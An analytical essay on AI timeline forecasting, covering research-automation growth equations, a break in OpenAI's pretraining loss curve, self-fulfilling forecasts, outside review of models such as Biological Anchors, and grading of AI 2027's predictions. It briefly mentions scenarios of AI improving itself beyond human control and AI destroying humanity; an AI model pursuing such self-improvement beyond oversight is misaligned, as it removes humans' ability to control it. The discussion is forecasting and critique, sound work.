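New training methods have already shifted trends in the other direction. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets a reward for success. From 2024 they used much more reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

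Epoch AI reports that training computation for the best models then grew more slowly than people had expected a year earlier, because labs moved their effort to later stages of training. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% that October. A forecaster in 2023 who predicted ability from the size of pretraining runs would have expected progress to slow just before it sped up.

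Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It may not have accelerated because companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like that.

The Direct Approach relies on a link between a model's prediction error and what it can do, and the same shift weakens that link. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same error in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Epoch AI had allowed for this in principle by treating its threshold as an upper bound, but it could not have known in 2023 how large the allowance should be.

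People also disagree about what caused the latest speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the capability index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speedup, so if agents doing research caused the second, it is odd that the two look so similar. On this view, METR's estimate that Anthropic now advances about twice as fast as before could mostly reflect reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

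### When AI does the research

Timeline models treat automated research as the change that matters most. They represent it with the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, except that the input, R, is research effort of any kind instead of experimental computation alone:

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and k is a constant. β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

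growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

If R stays constant, growth slows as S rises. For growth to stay steady, R has to rise fast enough to cancel the effect of β, which requires

growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β = r

The ratio r measures the returns to research. When r is 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples the efficiency of software.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls toward zero. The table sets λ to 1 and the time for the first doubling to one month.

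| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The same time | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 2 years |
| 0.7 | 35% more | 4.5 years |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the time for a thousandfold improvement from half a year to four and a half years.

Davidson's takeoff model applies equations of this kind to software and to chips. As in Kwa's model, people concentrate on the research tasks that AI can't yet do. When AI does half of all the tasks, the effort on each remaining task doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, unless there are too few chips for AI to do its share. In the model, investors also increase their spending faster once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Lucas would have recognised this as a rule about behaviour, although the 6% is an assumption, not an observation.

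The AI Futures Model separates coding labour from research taste. As coding becomes automatic, extra coders help less and less, because a company has only so much computation for experiments. Better taste still helps, since it raises the value of each experiment. In a simplified version, suppose that taste improves as S^m, where S is the level of software. Research effort then also rises as S^m, and growth speeds up without new chips only if m × r is above 1. If r is 1.2, m has to exceed 0.83.

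The AI Futures Project's simulations produce takeoffs ranging from a few months to a process that stalls until more chips arrive. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Kokotajlo called it the best existing model of automated research, but said he trusted it less about takeoff than about timelines because so few people have studied the phenomenon.

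Both models are also easy to misuse in the way Lucas described. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that, for a fixed difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because weaker systems have more time to speed up the research. That holds only if nothing else changes. A shortage of training data for difficult tasks, for example, could slow the takeoff, disappoint investors and delay AGI.

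### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The result depends heavily on r. The usual estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, and both rates are uncertain.

The estimates of the numerator in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* come to roughly threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026) found a lower figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than GPT-3, so the figure may not hold for the largest models.

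For the denominator, someone has to decide what counts as an input. The table gives r for several growth rates.

| Yearly growth in research inputs | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if it grows 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A company's research staff could plausibly grow 1.5-fold a year while its computing power grows three- or fourfold. Counting only staff puts r well above 1, but it credits staff with progress that extra computing power made possible. Counting only computing power puts r at 1 or below. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. That range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle.

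Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computation. They analysed the same data on four leading AI companies in two ways. In the first version, researchers could easily make up for missing computation, which would allow a software explosion. The second version adjusted for the fact that useful experiments get bigger as the leading models do, and labour then hardly substituted for computation at all.

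The most serious objection to all these estimates is Lucas's. The estimates come from years when people did the research and computing power grew several-fold annually, but forecasters apply them to a period when AI does the research and computing power barely grows. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers whether better algorithms depend on fast-growing computing power, and whether the time needed to train each new system would slow progress.

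*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes one way the change could matter. Some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Davidson's invented example is a design that saves 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company finds such a design and then builds much larger models, the design looks better every year, and the estimate of r goes up. The models couldn't grow like that during a software explosion.

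Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, using new algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But if it had used the new algorithms at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

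Davidson considers the effect small because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and computation doesn't grow much in that time. With the yearly figures above, though, the corrected growth rate is about three quarters of the original, and an r of 1.2 becomes 0.9. A modest correction is therefore enough to move an estimate this close to the threshold across it. The figures are illustrative, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

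### A break in OpenAI's loss curve

AI companies have started to publish some of what they measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining alone, and each model was tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

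In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in nine months than in the previous three years. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the lines give a speedup of four to ten times.

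Standard scaling laws suggest that steady growth in compute lowers loss by less each year. Under the law that the Direct Approach uses, each tenfold increase in compute closes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. If each year's growth closes 10% of the remaining gap, the loss falls by 10%, 9% and 8.1% of the original gap in successive years. For loss to fall seven times as fast under an unchanged law, effective compute in pretraining would have to gain more than seven times as many orders of magnitude a year as before. That is hard to believe unless effective compute had hardly been growing.

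OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong. In gw's account, the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and the company quickly trained larger versions. This fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks it should stand unless someone offers a better one.

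Part of the break could also come from the measurement. The held-out sample is small, and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can alter the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. It also thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account of OpenAI, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the smaller speedup at Anthropic.

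Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's has a matching break in early 2026. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly constant. They suggest that OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill until 2025 and mostly from pretraining since.

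The break is therefore weak evidence that AI has started to drive its own improvement, since catching up would produce much the same curve. The next year or two should help separate the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is driving it. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027.

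### Forecasts that change what they predict

Lucas's argument applies to forecasts as well as policies, because people who believe a forecast may act on it. Moore's Law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years, and chip makers kept close to that pace for decades.

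Moore's law held partly because chip companies planned their products around it, and Moore himself came to describe it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies kept to the schedule partly because they feared that a competitor would if they didn't. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips, so that the makers of machines, materials and design software could be ready at the same time.

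The causes behind the straight line on the graph also changed greatly. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend held because companies kept adding people to maintain it. Nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without Moore's prediction. Belief in the schedule could also sustain progress only to a point, and the industry issued its last international roadmap in 2016, when shrinking components further had become very hard and expensive.

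AI forecasts could work in the same way. Sarma and colleagues write that models based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. If investors read that AGI is due in 2028 and build more data centres as a result, they bring the date forward, and the forecast looks more accurate than its reasoning justified. Conversely, if a warning about 2027 persuades governments to slow AI down, the milestone comes late and the forecasters appear wrong.

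This makes a single date hard to score even after it has passed. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on choices, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. The AI Futures Project's latest dates do this to a small extent, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The published loss curves may soon provide a test case. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits for loss, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and time to develop better training methods. Loss would then level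 off while ability kept rising, and forecasters would have to re-estimate the link between them.

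## Criticism by outside experts

Outsiders such as titotal, Crox and Katja Grace found some of the worst faults in AI timeline models and in research on them. How much outside critics can detect depends on who they are, what they can see, what question they are answering, and whether the modeller has to reply.

### Reviews with a duty to reply

The IPCC puts each of its major reports through three rounds of review. Any scientist who declares relevant expertise can comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second draft, and governments comment again on the final draft of the summary. For the 2021 report on climate science, the rounds produced 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments. The authors must answer reviewers in writing, and senior scientists called review editors check that the authors have considered the comments properly. The panel publishes the comments and replies.

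Authors who are required to answer reviewers may still answer them badly. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said Himalayan glaciers would very probably vanish by 2035, which was far too early. Reviewers had questioned the passage, and the Japanese government had asked how certain it was, but the authors kept the date. After the error became a scandal, a 2010 inquiry by the world's science academies recommended that review editors insist that authors answer reviewers properly.

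In 2023, after failing to foresee inflation reaching 11%, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how it made forecasts. Bernanke interviewed staff and policymakers and compared the Bank with other central banks. His review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's recent errors were large but similar to those of its peers. The worse problems were that staff ran the forecasts on out-of-date software with makeshift fixes and that the main economic model had serious shortcomings. An outsider could have calculated the forecast errors from the Bank's publications but would not have learned about the software without Bernanke's access. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank agreed to act on all of them.

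AI timeline models have had no review process like this. Cotra released Biological Anchors as a draft in 2020, and the main criticisms appeared on blogs and forums over the next two years, with nobody responsible for deciding which ones she needed to answer.

The AI Futures Project asked for comments before it published *AI 2027*, and at least dozens of people read drafts. But the timelines model got only about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and one of its authors has said that almost none of those readers looked at its write-up. The project also asked a few professional forecasters to review the model, mainly to get their estimates of its parameters. This gave them little reason to question the equations, and none of them raised the problems with them that titotal pointed out two months after the launch.

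### Scoring the critics of Biological Anchors

Enough time has passed to check some of what critics of Biological Anchors wrote, so their critiques are a good test of informal review. The longest, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), is an imaginary debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues with Moravec and Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten quotes the objections of nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn, and Sarma and colleagues summarise a 2022 review by Jennifer Lin. The forum post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* adds a related objection. The table compares each point with events up to late 2026.

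| Critic | Objection | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The brain's computation says almost nothing about how much AGI needs | Open until someone builds AGI |
| Yudkowsky | The figure for algorithmic progress was a loose guess | Right; it was the largest error in Cotra's inputs |
| Yudkowsky | Researchers will reach AGI by a different route | Disputed |
| Yudkowsky | Enlarged GPT models will stall not far beyond GPT-3 | Wrong |
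| Yudkowsky | The forecast is too late | Probably right, judging by newer forecasts |
| nostalgebraist | The forecast is mostly an assumption that Moore's Law continues | Has mattered little so far |
| nostalgebraist | The algorithms figure rests on one study of image recognition | Right |
| Hobbhahn | Algorithms will improve faster, and growth rates need ranges | Right |
| Lin | Beliefs about the brain may outweigh everything else in the model | Partly right |
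| The forum post | The model should hardly narrow anyone's uncertainty | Mostly right |

Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing brains and chips by computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive.

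AI has improved steadily with effective compute since 2020, which supports Cotra's choice of what to measure. But this doesn't resolve the objection, because ability could rise smoothly with computation and still reach the human level at an amount unrelated to the brain's.

Yudkowsky also, in effect, applied the model to the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they made AI about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021. That is hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. At the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI later estimated, the factor is about 14 million, which is more plausible. This was a reason to doubt Cotra's figure, and anyone could have checked it in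 2020. The same test casts some doubt on any steady rate, since some old methods hardly improve however much computation they get.

He suspected that this loose parameter had helped produce the model's 30-year forecast. A rule credited to the writer Charles Platt says that every AI forecast puts the goal 30 years away. Later forecasts haven't followed the rule, and the AI Futures Project's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now about a year away.

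His prediction about new methods is harder to score. He thought that if AGI came as late as 2040, it would come from a method that nobody in 2020 knew how to use. His example of a small change in method was mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Many large models now use it, including DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4. He added that even such a small change would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it made the computation needed fall faster than by half every two years. At threefold yearly progress, the computation needed halves about every eight months. The calculation did fail for that reason, but the speedup came from many improvements, and Cotra's model had a parameter for that kind of progress.

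Yudkowsky's clearest miss was on scaling. He suspected that a GPT model enlarged to the size of a brain would behave like GPT-4 and not much better, though GPT-4 didn't exist yet. Later GPT models have gone far beyond GPT-4. In his defence, he specified the exact GPT design, which companies have since changed, and OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed almost flat from GPT-4 until 2026.

Yudkowsky also avoided giving dates. He wrote that naming particular years did harm, and said only that his median was well before 2050. *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the debate, reports that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for AI that improves itself beyond human control. He deserves credit for seeing that the forecast he criticized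 was too late, but not for the harder task of producing a better one.

The form of the critique also limits it, because Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the debate. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy claims that its model fits the past very well and Yudkowsky's character asks how, Yudkowsky writes only a note that he can't predict the answer. In a review like the IPCC's, Cotra would have supplied it. Yudkowsky's character also says he is too tired to read the report in full detail.

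Nostalgebraist compared the forecasts of Cotra's model under different assumptions about hardware. The model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware improved by about seven orders of magnitude, as Cotra expected, 52% if it improved by about three, and 34% if it didn't improve at all. He concluded that the forecast depended mostly on Moore's Law. That dependence has mattered little because spending has grown and algorithms have improved so fast, and his passing remark about algorithms turned out to be more important than his conclusion about hardware.

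Another blogger then misread his figures, thinking the model's estimate jumped from 34% to 52% when hardware improved by an extra factor of six, which would have made the model nonsense. A researcher who disclosed that he was married to Cotra pointed out that the jump covered almost three orders of magnitude, and the blogger corrected the post. The correction depended on someone who knew the model happening to see the mistake.

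Lin objected that uncertainty about a few quantities, such as how much of the brain's activity matters for intelligence, could dominate the discussion. People with different beliefs about them might then ignore the rest of the model. Kokotajlo did something like this when he kept Cotra's framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation needed. Faster growth has weakened the objection, because disagreement about how much computation is needed now changes the forecast date much less.

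The forum post argues that Cotra's model adds little information because its possible thresholds span more than 20 orders of magnitude. A rough calculation supports this. If someone spreads their belief evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, each one gets 5%. The chance of reaching the threshold in any one year is then about 2% at Cotra's long-run growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, and about 5% at the faster growth that followed. With beliefs this spread out, the forecast depends mostly on the growth rate.

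### Alexander's verdict and the replies to it

Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from computation and would be smooth enough to measure, but that one badly estimated parameter ruined her forecast. He thinks her record should encourage forecasters, because correcting that parameter alone would have given a forecast close to today's forecasts. He calls nostalgebraist right in spirit. He also gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly or, if it didn't, researchers would invent something better.

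Alexander judges the corrected model against current opinion, saying its date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". But AGI hasn't arrived, and today's forecasters use much the same growth data that went into the correction, so their agreement with the corrected model is weak evidence that it is right.

People who side with Yudkowsky also dispute Alexander's claim that no major change of method has occurred. They point to reasoning models such as GPT-5, which probably used only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander replies that this change is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude and affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. A commenter who defends Cotra adds that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so the gains amount to perhaps two years of progress.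 Benchmark scores rose faster after 2024, which suggests the change was larger than Alexander allows, though researchers still train these systems with deep learning.

Alexander's critics also reject his defence that the extreme anchors cancel out. Nematode worms account for almost all the computation in the evolution anchor. The critics see this as a sign that the method used to produce the anchors was unrealistic, so they consider the middle anchors suspect too.

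A reader of Alexander's post suggested that one parameter wasn't to blame, because the answer was already fixed by social pressure and Cotra would have changed something else to keep it. Alexander answered that she had little freedom, since there was only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The reader replied that when Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five things, and none was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She had also attributed most of the update to thinking and talking with people. This shows that she could have produced an earlier date in 2020, but not why she didn't.

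### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model ended with a more general claim. As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have either strong conceptual foundations or a good match with data before anyone makes decisions with it, and thinks this one had neither. titotal had seen people base major life choices on it. titotal declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that any yearly forecast would make readers overconfident, and advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

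The best version of this argument is about how readers use simulations. Many more people might change careers because of a simulation with thousands of runs than because two forecasters had a hunch about 2027, even if the simulation only restates the hunch. Yudkowsky, who expects AGI early, made almost the same complaint about Cotra's report, which he wanted people to throw out. He thought adding alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would only give it more authority.

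The history of *AI 2027* gives this worry some support. Kokotajlo has said that he and his colleagues first set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median, based partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but they kept the scenario in 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, partly because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time. They said so in a footnote, but many readers still assumed the published model had produced the scenario's dates.

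The AI Futures Project replies that it never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It compares the scenario to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which military planners find useful even though no wargame can predict a war. Lifland mainly argues that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about AGI even if they never think about it, because the degree costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. Advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't settle that decision. If AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree is 0.3%. Lifland gives 10% as an example of what someone might believe instead, which could lead to a different choice.

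Another defender of the model argues that in some fields, no plan may work well under every timeline. Someone in AI policy who expects AGI within a few years might take a job in the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise. A compromise might work poorly in both cases.

Publishing a model also lets others find its errors. titotal could find the bug in the research-speed equation because the equation was public. If the forecasters had published only their intuitions, they would have held the same beliefs with less chance of correction. This seems to be the project's strongest point, but it is a stronger argument for publishing models than for acting on them.

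Whether the bugs matter depends on the decision. Correcting them cut the model's estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A small precaution that makes sense at a 10% chance, such as saving a little more, makes sense at either figure, but a drastic step that makes sense only above 40% would have looked right in April 2025 and wrong after the corrections. titotal's warning therefore applies best to major decisions that are hard to reverse, and the project's reply applies best to small precautions.

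Sarma and colleagues take a similar middle course, advising governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, but not to organise policy around a date. Bernanke similarly recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts, which showed uncertainty as shaded bands around a central forecast, and publish alternative scenarios. Sarma and colleagues also warn against taking the argument for precaution too far, because people can justify almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

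### The case for independent validation

The same RAND report asks for much more checking of the models themselves. Its authors argue that small teams build the influential ones, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. titotal, Peter Johnson and Crox have done some of this work, but as individuals and on a small scale. The report recommends:

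- independent replication of models such as Biological Anchors, with sensitivity analysis
- competing models built on different assumptions
- "red teams" that look for scenarios in which a forecast would fail
- a shared record of the assumptions behind each model

It wants universities, governments, civil society groups and international partners to share the work, so that it doesn't depend on one institution.

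It also calls for forecasters to be independent of the companies whose progress they forecast. Its examples come from benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and released a different version. Neither case involves a timeline forecast, but the AI Futures Model now relies partly on Epoch AI's capability index, so a tainted benchmark score could affect a forecast even if the forecasting model itself didn't change.

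Forecasters and AI company staff share friends and incentives, which Sarma and colleagues think can lead them to make the same errors. This is plausible because the field is small. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Cotra now analyses data for METR, whose time horizons the AI Futures Project has extrapolated. Such ties don't always make forecasters sympathetic to companies, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI as a critic, but they do mean that many forecasters hear the same arguments from the same people.

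Formal review has its own weaknesses, as the RAND report illustrates. AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, while human researchers directed the work, reviewed it and checked facts. The report still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, ten years after Grace showed that the comparison was mistaken.

Outside reviews can also be too slow. Bernanke's review took about nine months, while the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives on the shortest credible timelines, most of what they propose will come too late. Bounties, like those the AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson, are much faster and very cheap.

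Bounty hunters can only check what a modeller publishes, and some of the most important evidence is inside AI companies. METR got access to some of it at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

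## Learning from the few predictions that have come due

Reviewers can find faults in a model before its forecasts come due, but they need outcomes to judge how accurate the forecasts are. A few outcomes are now known for AI timeline models, mostly benchmark scores, revenues and time horizons that forecasters predicted about a year ahead. Epidemiologists have far more experience scoring forecasts, because during the COVID-19 pandemic dozens of teams predicted the same numbers every week and soon learned how far off they were.

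### Half a million forecasts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on about 556,000 predictions of weekly deaths, covering 79 weeks and 55 places.

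Each team gave ranges as well as a central estimate, so the score had to reward ranges that were narrow but still contained the outcome. For a 95% range from l to u, the standard interval score is

score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Suppose a team gives a range of 800 to 1,200 deaths. If 1,000 people die, the score is 400, the width of the range. If 1,250 die, it is 400 + 40 × 50, or 2,400. A cautious range of 500 to 1,500 scores 1,000 either way. Teams do best on average by giving the range they really believe. Cramer and colleagues used a weighted average of such scores over several ranges, together with the error of the central estimate.

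The study compared every model with a baseline that assumed next week's deaths would equal last week's, and nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble, which combined all the eligible models each week, was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. It gave the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for three of the individual models.

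Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error, mostly because they hadn't allowed for deaths to rise. Most models also lagged behind changes in the trend, forecasting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

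### Thirty predictions, perhaps two tests

The Hub's forecasts were not all independent. A new variant that threw off a team's forecast for Florida probably threw off its forecast for Georgia too, and Cramer and colleagues warn that correlated errors make it hard to compare models rigorously. But the Hub ran for 79 weeks, through several separate waves of infection, while AI forecasters have been tested on the equivalent of roughly one wave.

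A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n predictions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | What 30 predictions are worth | What 300 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If predictions have a correlation of 0.5, then however many there are, they provide no more evidence than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it must be high for predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons and coding speedups, since all of them depend on how fast AI systems improve. A forecaster in early 2025 would have got most of them roughly right or most of them wrong in the same direction, depending on whether they guessed that pace correctly.

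### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario made many specific claims about 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these claims with what happened and expressed the results as a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, but individual results varied widely.

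| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace |
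| The same growth | The graph on the website | 66% of the predicted pace |

The last two rows use the same measurements. The coding error made the curve in the website's graph too high in 2025, so the grade depends on whether the scenario's prediction is the graph that readers saw or the model behind it.

The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, each weighted about equally however many predictions it contains. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They consider averaging individual predictions a worse guide, and the formula above supports them, because several predictions of one kind shouldn't count as several tests. But there is no neutral way to choose the categories.

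The choice significantly changes the dates. In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. The table shows that schedule stretched, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Average over categories | December 2027 | May 2029 |
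| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they used the AI Futures Model to adjust the stretched dates. With that adjustment, the 65% pace gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70–90%.

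Some of these grades are less reliable than they look. The pace of AI's speedup of software research got a low grade mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. They also had to guess whether any company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, since companies rarely publish such figures. And the grades apply to the scenario, whose dates didn't come from the timelines model.

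Benchmarks may also make the scenario look more accurate than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario's time horizons with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implies. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measurements perfectly and still be far too optimistic about how well AI does real research, which is what the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone concerns.

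### Forecasters who were too slow

Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against what happened in the previous 18 months. Some of his own forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

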